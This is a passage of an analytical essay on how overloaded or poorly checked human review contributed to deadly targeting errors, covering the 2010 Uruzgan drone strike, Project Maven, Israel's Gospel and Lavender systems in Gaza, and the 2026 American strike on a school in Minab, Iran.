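The ground commander knew none of this. He had heard that all Taliban fighters were to gather, that a second group was moving up from the south, and that women and children were leaving nearby villages. He thought the enemy was surrounding him. To reach him, Kandahar had to send a text message to Nevada, where the pilot would radio the controller, who would ask the commander to turn on his satellite telephone. The commander said he had told Kandahar between 08:20 and 08:30 that he was about to approve a strike, but the surviving record of his reports stops before 07:00. The day captain said headquarters would have stopped him.

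At 08:46 two Kiowa helicopters fired on the vehicles with missiles and rockets. The crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing. According to one of McHale's investigators, the vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when the Americans first saw them and 15 kilometres away when they were hit. Holder gives the second distance as 21 kilometres. According to Holder, the passengers were Hazaras, a people the Taliban have persecuted, and were travelling together at night for safety.

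Village elders identified 23 dead, while the military's internal investigation found 15 or 16. The official summary, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), gives "up to 23" killed and 12 injured, which is consistent with both counts. The two command posts waited 12 hours to report likely civilian casualties, although the Predator crew had reported women within six minutes and children within 25. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* adds that the special operations headquarters at first refused to report the casualties.

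### Was it data overload?

In January 2011 Air Force and Army officials told the New York Times that information overload was an underlying cause. They said the drone crew had to watch the video while following dozens of text and radio exchanges, and had not focused enough on the reports of children.

The transcript gives this little support. The crew read out the messages about children as they arrived and argued with them. They also had time to debate, on and off for more than two hours, whether one of the vehicles was a Chevrolet, a Suzuki, a Jeep or a Ford. Overloaded people would be expected to miss messages of every kind, but this crew's errors nearly all pointed the same way. They told the ground force promptly about a possible rifle, but argued over a possible child before reporting it. Campo warned about overload in May 2010, but thought it had not yet appeared in the current war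 because the pace was too slow.

McHale's explanation fits the crew better. He called their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and found that they had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the vehicles were harmless. That accounts for the added "possible", the untransmitted message about evading and the constant search for weapons. One of the screeners also complained that the crew's desire to attack got in the way of their assessments.

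The ground commander could fairly be called overloaded, and McHale found him "overly tasked". The commander was directing a search in which his men detained 70 people in two hours, while also following the intercepts, reports from his checkpoints and the movements of several aircraft. Much of this overload was avoidable, because staff at two headquarters could have checked the vehicles for him, but too few people were doing the checking, as at Fort Shafter in 1941.

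The number of intercepts may have misled him in another way. He testified that for every Taliban transmission there was "an equal ground reaction" by the vehicles. Suppose, with invented figures, that 12 messages an hour arrived at random and that the vehicles stopped, started or turned 21 times in three and a half hours. The chance that at least one message came in the two minutes before a given movement would be

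$$1 - e^{-12 \times 2/60} \approx 0.33$$

About seven of the 21 movements would then seem to follow an order that the passengers had never heard. More chatter would produce more such coincidences.

The crew, the screeners and both headquarters were all watching the same camera, so more viewers did not mean more verification. After the screeners identified another weapon, the pilot expected their messages to match his own radio calls, but McHale found that the screeners had made only one weapons report without prompting from the crew.

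Neither explanation accounts for how the episode began. Before the Predator crew had seen the vehicles, the controller had called them bad and said he was fairly sure the rules allowed an attack. Holder argues that the teams spent the morning establishing that a strike would be legal and never seriously asked whether the passengers were insurgents. He concedes that one case cannot show how common this is. His account leaves out the lawyer at Kandahar, who asked the right questions and reached the opposite conclusion under the same rules. The rules could have prevented the strike if the lawyer's advice had reached Khod.

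### Discipline and training

McHale concluded that the strike was within the rules of engagement but contrary to the intent of a 2009 directive meant to reduce civilian deaths. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the American and NATO forces, apologised to the Afghan people. He reprimanded four officers, including battalion and brigade leaders, and gave two junior officers a milder letter of admonishment. According to the Los Angeles Times, a reprimand usually ends an officer's career. McChrystal left any discipline of the drone crew to the Air Force, whose chief of staff acknowledged that "mistakes were made", according to a U.S. Air Force statement (2010).

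McChrystal also ordered harder training scenarios before deployment, a travelling team to train command posts in the field, standard terminology, and new instruction in reporting civilian casualties. He asked the Air Force for guidance on how to use drones. He accepted McHale's advice to ban the term "military-aged male", which the crew had used throughout, because it implied that every man was a fighter. Later Army guidance warned that the word "flanking" could also create unfounded assumptions about intent. These changes dealt with the errors McHale had found but did not reduce the amount of video.

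### Project Maven

In April 2017 Robert Work, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. Its first task was to automate part of the analysis of drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. People would label objects in old footage, and engineers would use the labelled images to train software to find similar objects in new footage.

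The team began with 38 classes of object. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who led it, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. The software was to flag objects in the video, and analysts would still decide what they meant.

Such software is useful for footage that nobody has time to watch. At Uruzgan it might have counted the passengers more accurately, but trained people were already watching the video and had seen both the children and the turn to the west. By 2026 the project had grown into the Maven Smart System, which American forces used to help select targets in Iran.

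## Computer-generated target lists in Gaza since 2023

In Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers have used software that goes further than Project Maven's first tools by suggesting which buildings or people might be targets. They used it most heavily after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed nearly 1,200 people in Israel.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) soon ran short of targets. Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then its chief, told ministers that aircraft had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that there were not that many approved targets. Ben Daniel (2026) takes this exchange from an Israeli newspaper in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a fierce critique of the war. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or more than 400 a day. In the 2014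 war it had attacked fewer than half as many in 51 days.

### From checking warnings to checking targets

Officers at NORAD had to work out whether an attack was happening. An officer who receives a proposed target has to check that the building or person matches the description in the file and that the army may lawfully strike the target.

Unlike NORAD, which could not choose how many alarms it received, an army that produces its own targets sets its own pace. The IDF has said that early in the war it shifted from choosing exactly which Hamas targets to hit to striking as many as possible. Officers can also have longer to check a target. A missile lands within half an hour, but a man can stay on a list for weeks, so officers can check whether he is a militant long before the chance to strike him, which may last only minutes.

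Mistakes are also harder to discover than in missile warning, where a false alarm becomes clear when no missile lands. If an air strike kills a man whom the software wrongly marked as a militant, his file may still list him as one until somebody investigates.

In 2021 an Israeli officer, writing as "Brigadier General Y.S.", published a book that proposed a machine to remove the "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. If only the finding is sped up, the people who approve the targets become the bottleneck.

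### The Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other physical objects as possible targets. The Israeli army first used it in an operation in 2021. According to the IDF (2024), it combines data from separate databases and suggests which objects an analyst should examine for links to an armed group. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, lists the material the army's targeting directorate works with: drone footage, intercepted communications, surveillance data, open sources, and the movements of individuals and crowds. Press reports say the Gospel's output includes an estimate of likely civilian casualties.

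Journalist Yuval Abraham revealed the Lavender program in April 2024 in an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. In *Lavender*, Abraham (2024) reports that the program uses mass surveillance data to score Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked men so that the air force could bomb them once they had gone home to their families.

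The IDF describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence on militants. It says its analysts use satellite images, intercepts, informants and captured documents, but does not specify which of these go into Lavender. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, has published commentary on a large facial recognition programme at checkpoints in Gaza, but this does not establish that Lavender uses the programme's data.

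### The April 2024 investigation

Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with computer-generated targets. They said that in the first weeks the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers could adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why someone was on them, although they knew that about 10 per cent of its selections were errors. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

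These officers could describe their own work and the orders their units received, but they were less able to say what lawyers and commanders later did with a file. The 20-second figure is one man's usual practice, and nobody has published an average. The 10 per cent figure comes from a sample of several hundred names that intelligence staff checked by hand, so its accuracy depends on their judgement of who was a militant.

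Abraham did not name the officers, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

The New York Times published its own investigation in December 2024, after interviewing more than a hundred people. Three officers told the newspaper that some units treated a person as a confirmed militant simply because Lavender listed him. The IDF (2025) replied that it did not know of any such cases, that any such case would breach its protocols, and that the newspaper had not presented them as a general trend. Most likely, practice varied, and some units skipped checks but not all.

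### The Israeli reply

The IDF first replied that Lavender was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack" (quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). It told the Guardian that it did not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. UPI (2024) found the distinction between a database and a target list unclear, because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, which makes a database of Hamas members a list of potential targets.

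In the IDF's fullest account, published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, an analyst independently examines the evidence behind a suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after hearing from other specialists. Nobody may identify a target based on either tool alone.

Much of the IDF's account is compatible with what Abraham's sources said, because the IDF describes its rules, while the sources describe what they did. A rule that requires an independent examination does not guarantee a long one, and a 20-second glance could be recorded as an ordinary approval. The two accounts directly contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts who is a militant. The IDF's use of the word "database" does not settle this, since software that cross-references intelligence could also use it to rank people.

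### How many people were wrongly marked?

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and 10 per cent were errors, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. This is not an estimate of how many died by mistake, because the army did not strike everyone on the list. Later checks may also have removed some names, although confirming that a target was male would have removed only women.

An error rate of 10 per cent can coexist with software that is right about nearly every civilian. Gaza had about 2.3 million people. Suppose that 40,000 were militants, which leaves 2.26 million who were not. The share of them wrongly marked would be

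$$\frac{3{,}700}{2{,}260{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{600}$$

If a lower threshold raised that share to one in 200, about 11,300 people would be wrongly marked. If the number of correctly marked militants stayed the same, a quarter of the list would be wrong.

The Lieber Institute's commentary dates the 37,000 names to the first six weeks of the war, which is about 880 a day. The table shows how many staff the army would have needed to review them all at that pace.

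| Time spent on each person | Work per day | Officers needed, working eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5 hours | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 147 hours | about 18 |
| 2 hours | 1,760 hours | about 220 |

The targeting directorate has hundreds of soldiers and analysts. They had other work and might not have had time to check every person for two hours, but ten minutes each seems feasible. So if checks typically took 20 seconds, a shortage of reviewers is a poor explanation. According to Fortune, Abraham's sources said the checks were short because most people on the list were too unimportant to justify more time.

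### How many civilian deaths did policy accept?

Even a list of militants with no errors would not have protected the people who lived with them. Two of the officers said that in the early weeks they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant, according to press reports quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The table applies a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike, and a hypothetical limit of five, to 1,000 strikes on homes.

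| Share of targets wrongly marked | Civilian deaths allowed per strike | People wrongly targeted | Most bystander deaths allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 100 | 15,000 |
| None | 15 | 0 | 15,000 |
| 10% | 5 | 100 | 5,000 |

Eliminating every identification error would spare 100 wrongly targeted people but would not change the number of bystander deaths allowed. Lowering the limit to five would reduce that number by 10,000.

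These reported limits are maximums, and the army cannot have reached them in strikes on most of the people listed. Fifteen deaths for each of 37,000 people would be 555,000 deaths, almost a quarter of Gaza's population. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. Ben Daniel notes that Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a toll of around 70,000 after long disputing the ministry's figures.

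The law prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Identification matters to that judgement because killing a man who is not a militant normally brings no military advantage. But once an officer knows that the man is a militant, checking his identity faster or more accurately does not help determine how many of his neighbours' deaths would be excessive. Somebody has to decide that on other grounds. If a commander has already set a limit, approving targets faster only means applying that limit more often. At 20 seconds per target, one officer could apply it 1,440 times in an eight-hour shift.

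The military denies that the numbers worked this way. In its 2025 statement, it said that thresholds for expected civilian harm determine how senior the approving officer must be, and that every strike still needs its own proportionality assessment. The Cipher Brief likewise describes a casualty threshold as one step in the decision in both the American and Israeli militaries. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that the IDF has at times set a number of acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official, but never as automatic approval for a strike.

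Both sides therefore accept that there were numerical limits, but disagree about how officers used them. If a junior commander can approve strikes within a limit on his own and never refuses one, the limit is in practice a permission. Israeli defence sources told Ynet that officers had rejected hundreds of proposed targets because of proportionality or the possible presence of hostages. This is evidence that officers did refuse some targets, but the rate of refusal cannot be calculated without the total number proposed.

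The estimate of who was in a building could also be wrong. The IDF acknowledged that officers occasionally based it on how much of the neighbourhood had evacuated. If 80 per cent of residents have left and a house normally holds ten people, the average is two people per house. But if families leave or stay together, each house contains either nobody or ten. The IDF also accepted that in certain phases officers lacked the time or resources for some other ways of estimating casualties, and argued that this did not break the law. That acknowledgement comes close to an official admission of overload, though at a different stage from the one Abraham's sources described.

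### Disputes and findings up to December 2026

*NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) revived the argument when it opened at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026. The documentary presents testimony from 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and its title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor conclude that the killing of civilians was intentional. One officer described hundreds of cases in which he knew that a family was at home, going about its normal life, and approved the bombing anyway. If his account is accurate, better identification would not have saved those families.

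The film is only partly new evidence, because the directors had already published some of the testimony in articles, and Abraham wrote the 2024 investigation.

The IDF at first objected that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. On 1 October it published a seven-point reply, reproduced in Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (2026). The IDF said its directives had never automatically authorised strikes that endangered a fixed number of civilians, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander. It also said most witnesses knew only the early intelligence stages. The Guardian, which produced the film, answered that some had taken part in final approvals. The Guardian also cited classified documents and more than 100 sources, according to Maariv's *אחרי תגובת צה"ל* ("After the IDF's response").

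Official findings have focused more on the strikes than on the software. In 2024 the UN Human Rights Office examined six attacks from the first two months of the war, on homes, a school, refugee camps and a market. UNOG's *UN Human Rights Briefing on IHL report* summarises the office's serious concerns about whether the army had distinguished civilians from fighters, kept harm proportionate and taken precautions. Those concerns would apply regardless of how the army chose the targets. A UN commission has since described the campaign as genocide, which Israel rejects. No court appears to have considered either tool. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss a scholarly analysis which finds that Lavender violates humanitarian law, though that finding is not legally binding.

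The documentary *NAZA* became free to watch online on 7 December 2026. i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026) reports that the military had still not said by then how many civilians and fighters died in the disputed strikes, or how often officers overrode the tools' recommendations. The override rate would be the most direct test of whether officers exercised judgement, although a low rate could mean either good recommendations or careless approval. An investigator would need a random sample of approved files, and the evidence behind each, to tell which. Netanyahu has instead called for an investigation of the film's participants, which may discourage other officers from describing what they did.

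## AI-assisted targeting and the Minab school strike in Iran, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The argument over Gaza had been about people whom software marked as militants during the war there. In Minab, American records had listed the school's site as military for years, and at least one analyst had noticed long before the Iran war that its use had changed.

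### What Maven did and what people did

American forces used the Maven Smart System to choose and plan many of their strikes. The system, supplied by the American software company Palantir, grew out of the drone video project of 2017. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), Maven generates possible targets, matches them with weapons and assesses the damage after a strike. It finds targets by cross-referencing classified databases with satellite images, intercepts and public information.

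Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems and now needed one. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports his description of the process, in which a commander identifies a target, receives a proposed course of action and orders the strike, all on the same screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says that number doubles every six months, so CSIS estimates that it has since reached about 80,000.

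Anthropic's language model, Claude, became part of Maven in late 2024. Accounts of its role differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says that Claude scanned and summarised documents. Defense One describes it as an interface that helped coordinate Maven's other parts but did not recommend targets itself. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, however, says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

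Defense One's version is more plausible, because Maven could already combine data and assess damage before anyone added a language model. A summary can still influence a decision, because an officer who reads it instead of the full file won't see any doubts it leaves out. Nobody has reported that this happened with the school.

People still had to approve every target. Defense One, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, lists the usual steps. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a no-strike list of protected buildings such as schools. A specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the result into a war plan, and operations staff issue the orders. A three-star commander normally gives approval, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

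Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the terms used earlier, they were in the loop. But target vetting, in which analysts check that the intelligence behind a target is accurate, is optional under American doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, it is unclear whether Central Command ordered the vetting.

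### The pace of the campaign

Cooper called the opening of the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 American assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The table combines Bloomberg's figures with a later count from DefenseScoop and the White House total that Klare reports.

| Date | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous count |
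|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 March | more than 2,000 | about 200 |
| 11 March | more than 5,500 | about 580 |
| After 38 days | more than 13,000 | about 290 |

The dip in the first week may only mean that the announced total was a few days old. The average over the whole 38 days was about 342 targets a day, slightly below the Israeli rate in the first weeks of the Gaza war, but the first day's total was more than twice that Israeli rate. Israel was also striking Iran, and by 11 March it had hit another 3,400 targets.

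The load formula shows how much checking such a pace allows. A day has 1,440 minutes, so *n* reviewers working round the clock have

$$\frac{1{,}440\,n}{1{,}000} = 1.44\,n$$

person-minutes for each of 1,000 targets. If a proper check takes longer than that, the reviewers fall behind. Central Command has not said how many people vetted targets, so the staffing figures in this table are assumptions.

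| Reviewers on duty at all times | Time per target on the first day | Time per target at the 38-day average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 7 hours |

Keeping 100 reviewers on duty would take at least 300 people on eight-hour shifts. Chad Wahlquist, an architect at Palantir, has said that Maven cut the number of intelligence officers needed for targeting analysis from 2,000 to 20. That is a company's claim about its own product, not a count of the reviewers in this war. But a cut that large could leave far less time to review each target. At the first day's rate, 2,000 people could spend a combined two days of work on each target, while 20 could spend less than half an hour.

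However, the first day's rate exaggerates the time pressure, because most of the opening targets had been identified before that morning. According to Albergotti, the Minab base was a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance. Ten reviewers working round the clock for the month before the war could have spent seven hours on each of 1,000 targets, or 33 minutes on each of all 13,000. The Washington Post reports that planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, but it is unclear whether the school was one of them.

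### A school on an old military list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. It was one of more than 30 schools of that name for children from families tied to the Guard or other state institutions, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Other children from Minab also went there. Neither the parents' jobs nor the base next door made the school a lawful target.

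The next table compares changes at the site with what happened in American records. It draws on the Associated Press, The Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times report and an analysis by Just Security.

| Date | At the site | In American records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A fence separates the building from the base, the watchtowers go, and three public entrances open | The listing stays military |
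| 2017 | Google Earth shows an outdoor play area | The listing stays military |
| 2019 | The school is in use | An analyst records the change in a tool with no link to the target database |
| 2022 | New walls separate a medical clinic from the base | The listing stays military |
| 2025 | The school is in use | The Pentagon cuts the office that was updating its no-strike lists |
| February 2026 | The school is in use | Central Command prepares the strike from the old listing |

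The school also had coloured walls and had been on the internet for years. Albergotti notes that Reuters found it in a list of Iranian businesses.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the main American database of possible targets. Each entry has a number and an agency responsible for updating it. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff was probably responsible for the Minab entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it, and its automated replacement is years late.

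The analyst's 2019 note went into one of these unconnected tools. An American official told the Associated Press that the finding had not spread far enough between intelligence and military staffs, and that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school. Others later reviewed the site several times without correcting the entry. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Democratic senator Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target and asked how analysts could formally report such concerns.

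Repeated reviews add little if they all use the same record. Suppose, hypothetically, that five reviewers each look at fresh evidence and have an even chance of noticing the school. All five would miss it only one time in 32, but if they all consulted the old listing instead, they would miss it every time.

The age of the images does not fully explain the mistake either. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the images in use were seven years old. That would date them to about 2019, when the fence, entrances and play area had already been there for at least two years. So someone either did not look closely at the images or trusted the label more than what the images showed.

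### The morning of 28 February

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. In Minab, teachers decided to send the children home and phoned their parents. State media closed schools across the country at 10:15. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered two young relatives a lift, but they said their own father was on his way. The first father heard the explosions ten minutes later.

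The time of the strike is uncertain. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45, and a satellite image from about 15 minutes earlier shows no damage. But Abdollah Karyanipak, who lost two sons, told The Washington Post that he reached the school at about 11:20, was waiting outside when it was hit, and heard three or four large explosions. A local media organisation with ties to the government was present at his interview, though that gives no obvious reason to doubt his timing.

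The attack struck at least five buildings in the compound. Eight munitions experts examined a video of a missile hitting a building near the school and thought it looked like a Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that neither Iran nor Israel has. Israel denied any role.

Estimates of the number of deaths vary.

| Source | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Local hospital doctors, at the end of the first day | at least 108 | not given |
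| O'Connor in Newsweek, November | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths | 157 to 168 | 123 of the 157 it identified |
| Iranian state media, as The Washington Post reported in March | at least 175 | "many" |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported in July | 182 | 168 |

Airwars' range is the most reliable because the group spent months identifying the victims individually. Judging by that range, the highest figure, 182, may have come from counting all 168 deaths in state media's total as children and then adding 14 adults.

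### An unpublished investigation

American officials knew within days that their own forces were probably responsible. On 11 March Reuters (2026) reported that outdated targeting data might be to blame. The same day The New York Times (2026) reported that, according to the preliminary finding of a military investigation, officers at Central Command had created the strike coordinates from outdated DIA data. President Donald Trump has continued to doubt that the missile was American. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

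A general from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and Central Command has held it since. In July, CNN's Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts review all the imagery and other intelligence about a strike. One American official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. Cohen's sources said the two could have run side by side, and that Central Command had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers. Other commanders still choosing targets in Iran might have avoided similar mistakes if they had known what went wrong.

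On 13 July, members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation into the school strike, Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, when O'Connor reviewed the campaign in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). By contrast, after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon admitted the mistake in less than a month.

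Until the report appears, most of what is known about the causes comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may be protecting their own agencies.

### Bad data, or a decision to use it?

Nearly all accounts describe the building's listing as out of date, but there is some doubt about what it said. One person told The Washington Post that the list described the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. None of these accounts suggests that anyone meant to hit a school.

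If CNN is right, bad data only partly explains the strike. Cohen's sources said that the databases carried warnings that information about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets for the start of the war. Adil Haque, a law professor quoted by Common Dreams, noted that the intelligence on many targets was more than ten years old and called the decision to go ahead "inexcusable". On this account, the commanders did not know that the building was a school, but they knew that they were relying on old information and could have had it checked.

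Defense One argues that Maven let the targeting process run faster than people could validate it. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts at Central Command, and three others said that older targets may not have been vetted again. If so, the overload was avoidable. As in Gaza, the attacking side set its own pace, and the school building was a fixed target. The United States could have started the war later or left the oldest listings for later strikes.

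### Too few people to check

In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian deaths and hired about 166 people for it. According to Michigan Public (2026), its teams helped commanders plan strikes and confirm that targets were military, and Hegseth cut them by 90 per cent. If the cut applied evenly to all 166, about 17 were left. Ynet's *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike* reports that senators also complained of cuts at Central Command.

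*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes work that might have exposed the mistake, such as mapping where civilians were before an attack. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

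The listing was wrong before the programme began and stayed wrong for the roughly three years it ran, so the cuts did not create the error. Wes Bryant, who joined the programme's central office in 2024, said that people there knew the no-strike list was out of date. The cuts stopped the work of updating it and so removed a chance to catch the error, but nobody can say whether the staff would have reached the Minab listing by February 2026.

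The shortage extended beyond civilian protection to targeting. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first directed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. By 2017 he could hardly find people for the jobs. He still thought a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### How much was AI to blame?

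Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources, among them former military officials, blamed analysts for either missing the changes in the satellite images or failing to enter what they knew into the database. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have found the school.

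The evidence supports the officials' account of where the error began. The false listing was older than the Maven Smart System, and a former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. Albergotti's claim about AI is weaker, because software finds a school on the internet only if somebody has set it up to look. The military had Maven in February, and the false listing still was not caught.

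According to Albergotti, people normally reviewed targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed something odd, they could ask for image-recognition software to compare old and new satellite pictures. The software might have detected the school, but only if a reviewer had first become suspicious, and a reviewer with only the old listing had little reason to be. Central Command appears to have strengthened Maven's automatic check for outdated entries only after the strike.

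Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that it is too narrow to ask whether AI mistook a school for a base. It argues that AI amplifies existing failures because it changes the conditions in which people exercise judgement. As a hypothetical example, if one old target listing in 100 is now a civilian building, a staff that prepares 50 targets a day would send forward one such mistake every two days, while a staff that prepares 1,000 would send forward ten a day from data of the same quality.

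This is the best argument for partly blaming AI, but it applies more to the campaign than to this strike. Planners in 2003 hit about half as many targets without Maven, and a base beside the Strait of Hormuz might well have been among the first targets in a smaller campaign. Some of the reporting O'Connor reviewed cites over-reliance on AI as a cause. To confirm that, investigators would have to show that a reviewer accepted the school as a target because Maven recommended it, and no published account shows this.

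### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

The United States had made a similar mistake long before such software existed. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away.

George Tenet, then director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), explained the error to Congress that July. An officer had the arms agency's street address and worked out its position by comparing it with addresses on other streets, a method unsuited to aiming bombs. The military then checked the result against databases that should have shown any protected building nearby. None had the embassy's correct location, although the Chinese had moved there in 1996 and American diplomats had visited. An intelligence officer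 doubted that the building was the arms agency and told colleagues, but could not stop the strike. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

The officer at Belgrade had the wrong location for the intended target, whereas the coordinates at Minab led to the intended building, but its description was wrong. The cases are otherwise similar. In both, a database missed a change that was visible from the street, later reviewers checked the target against the same faulty records, and one person's doubts did not reach those who could act on them.

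The Belgrade bombing is also hard to blame on speed. Tenet said that the arms agency was the only target the CIA had proposed in the campaign. The reviewers did not have a thousand targets to check, and they still failed to notice that the building was the embassy. At Minab, more time for each target would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to check something other than the database.

### Crootof's case against the institution

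The law professor Crootof (2026) argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the main fault lies in how the Pentagon decides what to strike, with or without AI. She argues that AI makes a bad process more dangerous by spreading old errors faster and adding new ones, and that keeping a person in the loop does not solve this because of automation bias. The public cannot rely on the companies either, because they want military contracts and do not pay for the harm when a product fails. She regards Anthropic as an exception because it refused to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. In response, the government labelled the company a supply chain risk and replaced its software.

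In her view, the Pentagon already knew how to do better. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan, and that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians. Preventing mistakes therefore helps an army to fight, but Hegseth's Pentagon scrapped the programme meant to prevent them.

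Crootof also sees a gap in the law. She agrees that a commander who makes an honest mistake is not a war criminal, but this means that a state can repeatedly kill civilians by accident without having to compensate anyone or change its methods. She proposes a system for compensating the victims of wartime accidents, which would recognise the harm and give the military a reason to prevent it. After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The United States paid $4.5 million to the dead journalists' families and the injured, and $28 million for the building. The families in Minab do not have a powerful government on good enough terms with Washington to negotiate for them.

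The crew of *Vincennes* mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, though she gives this as an example of an error by the ship's Aegis system. The correction makes little difference to her argument, which is about the design of the whole process.

A more serious problem is that blaming an institution can excuse individuals. Crootof wrote in April, before CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed the warnings. If that report is right, the process produced a warning, and people with the authority to stop chose to continue. Her argument is compatible with this, since a well-designed process would not let a commander skip vetting for convenience. But the process would also need to record who skipped vetting and why.

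### Using AI to check the targets again

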